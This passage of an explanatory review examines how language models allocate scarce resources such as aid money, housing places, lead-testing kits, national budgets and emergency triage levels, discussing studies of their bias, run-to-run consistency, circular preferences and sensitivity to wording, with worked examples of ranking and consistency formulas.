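Part of the explanation may be that models relied on reputation. The mayor began with each recipient's scores on standard tests. In Grok 4's runs, the number of tasks a recipient got had a correlation of 0.88 with these scores but only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Grok 4 kept giving work to recipients with good test scores even when others were giving better returns, so it favored status more than efficiency.

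The score also builds in a value judgement, because multiplying the two measures makes halving fairness acceptable if efficiency doubles. The prompt asked for both goals without saying how to weigh them, so a model with a low score may have made a different trade-off. That can't explain Grok 4's result, since a simple rule beat it on both measures. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that the best way to make a model follow a particular criterion was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", which brings in the model's own ideas of what is fair. A model acting as mayor might therefore have scored better if told to maximise efficiency × (1 − Gini).

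The story about the town was also flawed because the prompt described the recipients' test results as measures of "the model's ability". An allocator could have worked out from this phrase that the townspeople were programs and that nobody's livelihood was at stake.

### Pressure and persuasion

Shi and colleagues added four kinds of pressure to the standing instructions of ten models. Promising a reward for equal distributions and threatening a penalty for unequal ones each raised fairness by about 0.08 on average. Efficiency fell by 7.3 points with the reward and 6.3 with the threat. Appeals to social norms and to fairness as a value raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most. Under threat, its fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its efficiency fell from 72 to 53.

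Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign that models are easy to manipulate. But the threat also indicated what the model's operator wanted, and an institution would want a model to respond to that. It would be dangerous if a model gave more to a *requester* who threatened or flattered it, but this experiment did not test that.

They also limited nine models to one sentence of reasoning, which raised inequality in eight of them but raised efficiency in only five and lowered it in four. They concluded that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but a utilitarian would want a gain in efficiency in return for the added inequality, and often there wasn't one.

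### Aid requests, test kits and national budgets

A model dividing money can avoid choosing between people by splitting it equally. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. The typical model split the money equally every time when the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, but just 3% of the time when they differed only in the cause of the hardship.

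On average, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job to look for a better one. The second group got $691 more than people whose hardship had a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Within this last group, those who had taken a step such as starting treatment got $795 more than those who had not.

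This looks inconsistent with the kidney study, in which models mostly refused to decide by blame. There, though, the patient had given up the habit and had the same prospects as the rival. Lukk's requests gave no such assurance, and a model might predict that rent money would do less good if the drinking continued. That can't easily explain why someone who quit their job should get less than someone who was laid off, since the money covers the same rent. Lukk took the ranking of causes from research on how the public judges welfare claimants, and doubts that models should copy it.

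Models can also misjudge need when they have to find the facts themselves. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits for children among neighbourhoods in Chicago, New York and Washington. The models searched the web and ranked neighbourhoods by four criteria, including past lead exposure and the number of untested children. Across five set-ups, the models' top three for each city included an average of 46% of the three highest-risk areas. The best set-up, ChatGPT 5 in Deep Research mode, reached 66%.

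Each set-up had only nine places to get right, and the prompt did not say how to weigh the criteria, so some disagreement is reasonable. Two of the five set-ups made a less excusable error by leaving a Washington postcode out of their top three when its rate of high lead levels was almost twice that of any other. Afane and colleagues report that models used outdated figures and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving evidence. The models thus put a place's reputation for hardship ahead of its measured need. Judging a researcher's need by nationality carries the same risk.

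A correct allocation is harder to define at the scale of a national budget. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, with six runs per model and country. On average the models gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with a real share of 40–45%. They gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice its real share.

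The comparison probably overstates the gap. The real shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to between 85% and 102%, leaving little or nothing for education, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund. The list of spending options and the wording of the prompts may have influenced the answers too. Pensions made up five of the 72 sub-categories, so an even split would have given them about 7%, and GPT-4o gave them about 8%. The prompts described housing shortages as a problem in both countries. Finally, real governments have obligations to existing pensioners that don't apply to a model allocating a budget from scratch.

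Such a budget could still influence the people who read it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024), in which people talked to a politically slanted model and then divided a budget among four areas of government. The participants' allocations shifted toward the model's slant, even when it went against their earlier preferences.

### Grants and disaster relief

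Research funders face the same trade-off between promise and need. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) warns that using models' scores to assess grant applications could shift money from survey research to virus research, although human panels have biases too. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), which used British government funding calls from 2023, suggests that human experts may be more open than models to new problems and to promising young researchers. It also warns that a model's developer could influence funding for politically sensitive subjects. These are predictions, and neither paper studied a funder that had replaced reviewers with models.

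Some of the relevant work on disaster relief uses conventional machine learning. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) ranked subdistricts of Bangladesh for aid after the 2022 floods. Training the system to reduce regional bias lowered a standard measure of accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, but it changed the rank of 70.6% of the subdistricts. Two systems can therefore be almost equally accurate and still prioritize different places, so a relief agency can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

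The structure of a rule can have a similar effect. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) compared rules that add up weighted factors with hierarchical rules, which serve one group before moving on to the next. When budgets are extremely tight, the results of a hierarchical rule depend heavily on group size. With 100 grants and 90 people in the top group, the next group gets ten grants, but if the top group grows to 100, the next group gets none.

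*AllotNet* (2026) responds to a 35.8% fall in governments' humanitarian aid. It warns that allocating aid purely by cost-effectiveness can exclude the most vulnerable people, and that human decision-makers favour their own groups. It proposes a small, readable model that represents the judgement of many cultures, with a person making the final decision. The evidence so far comes from a simulated population whose answers the researchers fixed in advance. It shows that the method can recover known preferences, but not what real people would want.

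Researchers have used language models in two ways in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public projects. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), the model acts as a social planner and picks the projects itself within a fixed budget. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026), Thach, Sha and Chan had models write the rule that turns votes into a list of winning projects. On more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, these rules generally gave residents more of what they wanted than existing rules did, and were about as fair. A city council could test such a rule on past votes before deciding whether to adopt it.

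## Does the same ranking come out twice?

A budgeting rule picks the same projects every time a council runs it on the same votes, even if a language model wrote the rule. A model that ranks people itself may not repeat its ranking, because it usually picks each word at random from the likely next ones. *Street-Level AI*, the 2025 homelessness study by Pokharel and colleagues, tested this in two parts. In one, eight models, most of them fairly large for their time, made ten choices between households, and in the other, two small models ranked 1,584 real households.

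### Ten choices between households

The ten choices came from Kube and colleagues' 2022 experiment with members of the public, where one household in each pair got transitional housing and the other an emergency shelter. In every pair, one household was more likely to become homeless again if it got only a shelter bed, while the other was more likely to stay housed if it got the transitional place. Kube and colleagues called it "outcome-oriented" to give the transitional place to the second household. This differs from greatest benefit first, because a household that would do well anywhere also has a good expected outcome, even though it gains little from the transitional place.

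Participants who saw only facts such as income and disability made about four outcome-oriented choices in ten, regardless of the priority they showed in a later task. When participants also saw forecasts of low, medium or high risk, those who favoured need made 2.7 outcome-oriented choices on average, and those who favoured outcomes made 6.8. The forecasts apparently helped them act on priorities that they could not apply to the raw facts.

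In the final task, 65% of participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts earlier in the session favoured outcomes, compared with 34% of those who had not.

The ten pairs exaggerate how often the two priorities clash. In random pairs from the same city's records, the priorities would lead to different choices 1.5% of the time with three levels of risk and 33.5% of the time with exact probabilities. With exact probabilities and five households competing for one place, they would clash 63.1% of the time.

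Pokharel and colleagues gave the pairs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its experimental reasoning version, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. Each model answered every question ten times in each of four conditions.

| What the model had to go on | How it chose |
|---|---|
| Facts about each household | Favoured need in some pairs and outcomes in others |
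| Forecasts without the facts | Kept to one priority; only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured need |
| Facts, with the model making its own forecasts first | Much as with the facts alone |
| Facts and ready-made forecasts | Moved towards its forecast-only choices, except for the DeepSeek-style Llama |

The models therefore responded to ready-made forecasts much as people did. Pokharel and colleagues also report that making a forecast first did not push models towards outcomes, whereas seeing forecasts had swayed about a third of people. But all of Kube's participants had first guessed the risks themselves, and those who shifted had also seen the algorithm's answers. A model that makes its own forecasts is closer to the participants who did not shift.

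When a model judged the same pair ten times, its answers mostly agreed. It was inconsistent across different pairs, and might favour need in one and outcomes in the next. These results give no reason to expect that two full rankings by the same model would look almost unrelated.

### Building a ranking from pairs

For the ranking, the researchers used questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people had answered in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Because the answers were confidential, they used only models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat. These have about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4 and the other larger models in the first part, and weaker still about current ones.

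Comparing every family with every other would have taken 243,253 questions. The researchers instead gave each pair a 40% chance of inclusion and combined the answers with a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, describe as a random walk:

1. For each pair, record the share of comparisons that each household won.
2. Imagine a walker standing on one household. The chance of moving to a given rival is the share of comparisons that the rival won against the current household, divided by the largest number of opponents that any household has faced. Otherwise the walker stays put.
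3. Let the walk continue until the share of time spent on each household settles down. That share is the household's score, and the scores give the ranking.

Suppose a model compares households C, D and E 15 times per pair. C beats D 10 times and E 12 times, and D beats E 10 times. Each household has two opponents, so a walker on C moves to D with probability (5/15)/2, or 1/6, and to E with probability (3/15)/2, or 1/10. In the long run, the walker spends 57% of the time on C, 29% on D and 14% on E.

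Counting wins would give the same order here. The walk is more useful when households have faced different opponents, because a win over a strong household counts for more than a win over a weak one. The walker is on strong households more often, so it has more chances to move from them to a household that beat them.

*Street-Level AI* describes a slightly different calculation, in which the walker must move at every step. In the example, that would change the scores to 38%, 36% and 26%, almost hiding the gap between C and D. Negahban and colleagues tested this variant on simulated data and found that repeating the comparisons more often did not eliminate its errors. The paper's description may just be imprecise, and the choice of method is unlikely to explain the results below.

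### Two runs of the same model

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, ρ. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* households without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a household's two places. If one run ranks five households C, D, B, E, A and the next ranks them D, C, B, A, E, four households move one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

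| Group | Llama 3 8B, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek 7B, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

For young people, DeepSeek's second ranking was almost unrelated to its first. The five questionnaire answers that best explained each ranking barely overlapped between runs, and a missing answer was often among them.

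The rankings also bore little relation to the official scores. Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were all slightly negative, from −0.20 to −0.07, and DeepSeek's ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. With the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, another tool that St. Louis used, correlations for the two models ranged from −0.03 to 0.16. Rankings that change so much from run to run can't closely match any fixed standard, so the low correlations are partly a result of that inconsistency.

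Caseworkers can depart from the scores, so the researchers also checked which rankings best predicted who actually received intensive housing help. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received this help above a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

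| Group | Recipients | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 68 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 116 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 103 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models predict caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores do, but their results support this only weakly. For single adults, the 95% confidence interval for the VI-SPDAT (0.62 to 0.76) overlaps those for Llama's two runs (0.54 to 0.69 and 0.55 to 0.70). For families, no predictor did clearly better than chance. The VI-SPDAT also had an advantage, because caseworkers were supposed to use it. Many placements depended on which kind of housing was free that week, which no ranking of need could predict.

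### Why the two runs disagreed

Each run seems to have used its own 40% sample of pairs, although the paper does not state this outright. Two separate samples would share only 16% of all pairs, so the results would differ somewhat even if the model always gave the same answer to the same question.

But sampling error can't explain correlations this low. Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, so a household's share of wins has a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points. A consistent ranking would spread those shares from 0 to 100%.

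Pokharel and colleagues ranked the same three groups again in *Can LLMs Rank?* (June 2026), drawing a separate 40% sample for each of the two runs. This time they measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In the five-household example, the rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so τ is 0.6, whereas ρ was 0.8.

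Llama 3 8B, which had managed a ρ of 0.13 to 0.25 in 2025, now reached a τ of 0.88 to 0.92. The households, the model and the sampling rate had not changed, but much of the set-up had:

- The new prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help now. The 2025 prompt had simply asked who should get transitional housing.
- The model had to add a short reason, which the researchers found made it more consistent.
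- The model could declare a tie.
- The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to a low 0.1.
- A second model read each answer to extract the decision, because the stated choice and the stated reason sometimes contradicted each other.

The study doesn't show which change mattered most. An order effect may have contributed in 2025. If a model mostly picked whichever household was listed first and the order was random, each comparison would be close to a coin flip, and two rankings would be almost unrelated.

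The 2025 result is therefore evidence about one way of questioning small models, not a limit on what they can do. The 2026 figures are closer to a best case, because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make the answers more consistent. An agency that wrote its own prompt without such repeated revision could get results anywhere between the two.

Even with a τ of 0.88, Llama's figure for families, the two runs put 6% of pairs in opposite orders, or about 14,600 pairs among 698 families. Most of these pairs are probably families ranked close together. Swapping them matters little in the middle of the list, but at the cut-off it can decide who gets housing.

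### Circular answers

A model's answers can be the same in every run and still contradict each other within a run. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel and colleagues measured consistency within a run by counting circular triads, which are sets of three households where the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

A formula finds the number of circular triads, *T*, without listing them. Among *n* households there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three. In every set that isn't circular, exactly one household beats both of the others. A household with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 sets, so

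*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2.

Suppose a model follows the need scores of the five shelter households in every pair but one, where it puts A (need score 4) ahead of D (11). C then has four wins, D and B have two each, and E and A have one each. There are ten sets of three, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so *T* is 10 − 8 = 2. The two circles are D over B over A over D, and D over E over A over D.

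The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares *T* with the largest number of circles possible:

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max, where *T*max is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if it is even.

For five households *T*max is 5, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means no circles, and 0 means as many as possible. If the model had instead put D (11) ahead of C (12), it would also have made one mistake, but ζ would have been 1, because the answers would still form a valid ranking. ζ measures only whether the answers contradict each other, so a model with a perfectly consistent bias would also score 1.

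ζ also depends on the number of households, so Pokharel and colleagues separate out the circular share, *r*, which is *T* divided by the number of sets of three. (The paper's formula for *r* divides by the number of pairs instead, but this is a slip, since its definition and later steps use sets of three.) In the example *r* is 2/10, or 0.2. For an odd number of households,

ζ = 1 − *r* × 4(*n* − 2)/(*n* + 1).

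The multiplier is 2 for five households and rises towards 4 as the list grows, so if *r* stays constant, ζ falls towards 1 − 4*r*. If *r* is 0.2, ζ would be 0.6 for five households, about 0.28 for 30 and close to 0.2 for several hundred. Comparing ζ between a short list and a long one is therefore misleading without an adjustment for length.

In the St. Louis data, *r* stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with a Bradley–Terry simulation in which households were evenly spaced on a scale of strength. Almost all contradictions in the simulation were between near neighbours, so the share of contradictions fell rapidly as the list grew. The researchers infer that the models also give contradictory answers about households that are far apart on the scale.

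The inference is weaker than it looks because the researchers made the shorter lists by drawing households at random from the full list. The average circular share would therefore stay about the same, whatever caused the circles. The simulation also extended the scale with each household it added, whereas new households in a real city mostly fall within the existing range.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested whether a model's contradictory choices are just random variation around a single ranking. In that case, a model that usually puts A before B and B before C should put A before C at least as often as it chooses the favorite in the more lopsided of those two pairs. Every model tested broke this rule significantly often on every dataset, including the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare.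 A single ranking may therefore hide real conflicts between a model's priorities, such as when it judges some pairs by age and others by number of lives.

### Consistent within a run, unstable between runs

High consistency within a run doesn't guarantee agreement between runs, or vice versa. If a judge invents a new ranking every morning and answers every question according to it, each day's answers are free of circles, so ζ is 1, but τ between days averages 0. A judge who repeats the same contradictory answers has a low ζ but a τ of 1, because comparing the same pairs twice gives identical rankings.

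*Can LLMs Rank?* tested three small models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. Besides the St. Louis households, the models ranked 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, using a prompt that described the Emergency Severity Index.

| Group | ζ: Llama | ζ: DeepSeek-style | ζ: Qwen | τ: Llama | τ: DeepSeek-style | τ: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
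| Families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama's choices contradicted each other least in every group, while Qwen's had the highest agreement between runs. For families, about 3% of Llama's sets of three were circular, compared with 5% of Qwen's. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that someone who checked only one measure could choose the wrong model for their purpose.

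Llama's lead in consistency is clear, but Qwen's lead in agreement comes mainly from the families. For emergency patients, the three models were within 0.003 of each other, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs. The example of the imaginary judges proves that the two measures are independent in principle, but the data support only the weaker claim that the model with the fewest circles is not always the most repeatable.

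Pokharel and colleagues suggest that an agency choosing a model start with about 30 cases, compare every pair and calculate ζ. If ζ is low, the model's choices contradict each other, and more comparisons will not change that. If ζ is high but two runs disagree, they recommend collecting more comparisons. In a simulation with 30 households and a ζ of about 0.86, τ was roughly 0.55 when each run covered 20% of the pairs. It rose steadily as the runs covered more pairs, while the estimate of ζ stayed the same.

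That remedy works only if too few comparisons caused the disagreement. The judge whose ranking changes every morning also has a high ζ and a low τ, and asking about every pair would not help. An agency can tell the two cases apart by repeating some of the questions in a second run. If many answers change, the model or the prompt is causing the disagreement.

A low ζ matters even when the ranking is stable. If a model puts D over B, B over A and A over D, who comes first depends on how the answers are combined. D could fairly object that its place was set by a mathematical convention that nobody chose as a priority rule.

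### Repeating the question with stronger models

Later tests of stronger models involve other tasks, so they can only suggest how such models would rank the St. Louis households. In the most recent, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. For 500 of the pairs, Han and Kim ran the whole comparison three times.

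| Model | Same verdict all three times | Same verdict in both orders | τ with the voters' ranking of nine chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 78.5% | 0.17 |

Current models mostly repeat their verdicts, but stronger ones don't necessarily do so more often. Opus and Sonnet changed their verdicts more than the smaller Haiku did. Asking about the same pair again is a stricter test than comparing two rankings, because occasional changes partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

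The last column shows instability that re-running one model can't reveal. An agency that switched model suppliers could get a substantially different ranking even if both models were highly repeatable. More verdicts also wouldn't make every model agree with the voters. With up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Opus, Sonnet and Luna still failed to settle on the voters' favourite in 26% to 70% of pairs. This shows disagreement more than error, because voters' tastes are not a standard of correctness.

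Stronger models seem to give fewer circular answers. *Utility Engineering* reported in early 2025 that the share of sampled triads with circular answers fell below 1% in the largest models it tested. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *AI Revealed Preferences* across 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. They asked models to choose between two tasks and then perform the chosen one, so the choice had a consequence for the model, but not for any requester.

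*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test and found less coherence than this earlier work suggested. It varied the details of an option and looked for reversals. In a shelter, for example, a model might rank D above C and agree that an extra child strengthens D's claim, but then rank C above D when D has the extra child. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The smallest model scored 58.2% for coherence with reasoning, while two larger versions scored 54.1% and 41.3% without it.

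A current reasoning model would therefore probably do better than the two small models did in 2025. But agencies that can't send confidential files to an outside company have to choose, as Pokharel and colleagues did, among the models their own computers can run.

Repeatable answers can also be wrong. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran several medical triage methods ten times on each of 50 scenarios. Agreement between runs was at least 0.84 for every method, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An unaided language model still gave the wrong urgency level in all ten runs for 12 of the scenarios, usually rating the patient as too urgent. A majority vote over the runs would not have corrected any of those 12.

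### Same cases, different wording

An institution could eliminate most variation between runs by lowering the temperature or storing the first answer, but the result would still depend on the wording of the question. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the top 20 from a list of genes, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Some models gave very stable answers to each prompt, yet their two lists had few genes in common, so repeating one prompt would not have revealed the problem.

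Wording can also affect how consistent a model is. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured contradictions by the fewest answers one would have to discard to leave a valid ranking. (In the shelter example, one would have to discard only the answer that put A ahead of D.) Small changes to the prompt altered this number as well as the models' choices, so an agency that rewrites its prompt can't assume an earlier consistency check still applies.

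A model's deployment context may affect its rankings more than the wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 countries on various traits, 20 times under each condition. Rewording the question significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9% of cases, whereas changing the deployment context did so in 35.6%. Many of these shifts were small. On subjective traits, countries moved by about one place on average between contexts, and by six at most, but when a model rations resources, one place can decide whether a household next to the cut-off receives them.

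A model's ranking may also vary with the form of the answer. The models in Lukk's study divided money among aid requests, rated the requests one at a time, and ranked them in groups. How a request framed the need had a large effect in all three formats, which suggests that at least this default priority does not depend on the format.

Telling a model what kind of person to be has less predictable effects. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) added a sentence to its prompts describing the model as either generous and caring about others or selfish, then asked it to rate the fairness of different divisions of resources. Some models changed their ratings, but not in a consistent direction. With the generous persona, some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated certain divisions as less fair, including envy-free ones. An agency that opens its prompt with "you are a compassionate caseworker" may therefore change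 the ranking without making it more compassionate.

Translating a patient's symptoms can change the advice a model gives, even though it should not change how urgent the case is. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times per condition. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic, but never in Japanese or Hindi. Translating the Japanese prompt back into English brought the rate back to roughly the English level, so a poor translation was not the cause.

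The model apparently guessed the patient's country from the language. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate of emergency recommendations by up to 76.7 percentage points for prompts in languages other than English, while placing an English speaker in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 6.7%. Adjusting for country could be sensible, since health systems differ in where they send people with such symptoms, but it makes no sense to give two patients at the same American hospital different recommendations because one of them writes in Japanese.

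Wong tested one set of symptoms and did not ask the model to rank patients against each other. The severity scores ranged only from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 across languages. A hospital that ordered patients by those scores would have treated the six versions almost alike, while one that first admitted everyone the model sent to the emergency room would have favoured English and Arabic speakers. If every prompt stated the patient's location, the model would not have to guess it.

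## How labels and personal details move people in the line

Wong changed the language of a prompt and kept the patient's symptoms the same. This is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change one detail of a case, ask the model again and record whether the patient's place in line changes. In an emergency department, that place depends largely on the patient's Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, where level 1 is the most urgent. A patient who is moved from level 2 to level 3 joins the largest group in the waiting room.

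Suppose a researcher describes each of 100 patients to a model twice, once as a man and once as a woman. The model rates the woman's version as less urgent in nine pairs and the man's version as less urgent in five. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the urgency level changes, is 14%, and the net shift is 4 percentage points against women. If the split were seven and seven, neither sex would lose out overall, but 14 patients would still have a level that depended on their sex. A model may also change its answer when nothing in the case has changed, so a careful researcher repeats some questions to see how many flips are noise.

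### Which details should count

When changing a personal detail changes a patient's triage level, that is a fault only if the detail should not matter, and researchers disagree about which details those are. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* assumes that sex and race should never change the level, because the ESI guidelines have no separate rules for them, but concedes that sex can be medically relevant. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) say that race, language, insurance and housing should not count unless they alter how ill the patient is, but accept that a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance warning may sometimes count.

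Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, gave GPT-4o-mini 220 records from a Boston hospital and added a sentence about each patient's circumstances. The sentences came in 32 pairs, such as one about good private insurance and one about no insurance. In three-quarters of the pairs, the two sentences led to significantly different average levels on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), where chance alone would produce one or two such pairs. Some topics moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not, so the model may have reacted more to the topic than to what the sentence said about it.

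GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same ESI level to come by ambulance. The model would therefore tend to favour White patients even without information about race. But people who come by ambulance probably are sicker on average, so hiding this detail from the model would remove useful information.

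Zhang's sentences also included other facts. The patient who came by car had recognised his symptoms promptly, while the one who came by ambulance had struggled to find transport, and a delay in treatment can matter medically.

### How accurately models assign levels

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* also compared language models with older methods on hospital records from Boston and South Korea, which use similar five-level triage scales. For Boston, the researchers took the triage nurse's level as correct. For South Korea, they used levels that experts agreed on afterwards. The table gives the share of patients who got the correct level, and agreement on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect.

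| Method | Boston: correct | Boston: kappa | Korea: correct | Korea: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a conventional method that used no free text | 59.3% | 0.41 | 35.1% | 0.11 |
| BioBERT, an older and smaller medical language model | 67.9% | 0.57 | 48.4% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 56.8% | 0.56 | 52.0% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o shown 40 similar past cases | 67.8% | 0.65 | 71.8% | 0.67 |

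The researchers conclude that language models substantially outperform the older methods. That conclusion fits the Korean results better than the Boston ones. In Boston, where the older methods had trained on 10,000 earlier visits to the same hospital, BioBERT was correct as often as the best version of GPT-4o. In Korea, the older methods had trained on only 689 patients from a different hospital and did much worse.

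GPT-4o tended not to assign level 1. With a plain prompt, it rated 31.8% of the Boston patients as less urgent than the nurse had and 11.4% as more urgent. Adding similar past cases to the prompt cut the share rated less urgent to 14.3% but raised the share rated more urgent to 18.4%.

A model that rated every patient one level too low would still rank them correctly, but a hospital treats a level 1 patient at once, so the level matters too. Calibration is the match between a model's predicted risks and what happens to patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. In four studies of adults, AI tools ranked patients by risk well, with a pooled AUC of 0.874. But many of the prediction studies reported calibration poorly, and the review's findings on fairness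 were projected from assumptions rather than based on observed outcomes.

### Sex and race

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tested seven models for bias using about 190 Boston patients, each written in 12 versions to cover every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Average urgency levels differed significantly by race in all of them except o3-mini and Gemini. GPT-4o-mini and both Claude models also rated women as more urgent than men. The widest gap the paper highlights was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05.

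The paper states that White men were the least favoured group in every model, but its figures show them last, or joint last, in only three of the seven. Even so, the pattern is contrary to the usual one in human triage. Sax and colleagues found that nurses were more likely to underrate the urgency of Black patients, whereas GPT-4o-mini and the Claude models rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients with the same symptoms. The paper suggests safety training may have caused this.

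Two newer models instead favored men. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the sex and first name in 9,346 Boston cases and tested five models. The share of cases in which the swap changed the urgency level ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman's version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man's. The same ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash and close to 1 for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2.

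A model can have a high flip rate without a large bias against either sex. Gemini flipped 11.7% of pairs, with 1.34 flips against the woman for every flip against the man. That is about 6.7% of pairs against the woman and 5.0% against the man, a net shift of 1.7 points against women. Nemotron flipped almost four times as often, but its ratio was 0.92, so its net shift was only about 1.8 points, against men. DeepSeek's flip rate was above GPT-4.1-Nano's 9.9%, so its net shift against women must have been more than 3.6 points.

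For a human comparison, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained Mistral NeMo 12B to copy the triage levels that staff had assigned in Bordeaux and in Boston. A model that imitates nurses well should also pick up their habits. When the researchers swapped the patient's sex, the model was more likely to give the woman's version the less urgent level, by 1.1 points in Bordeaux and 2.2 points in Boston. Gemini's 1.7-point shift is therefore about what one might expect from a model that copied the Boston nurses, while DeepSeek's shift is larger.

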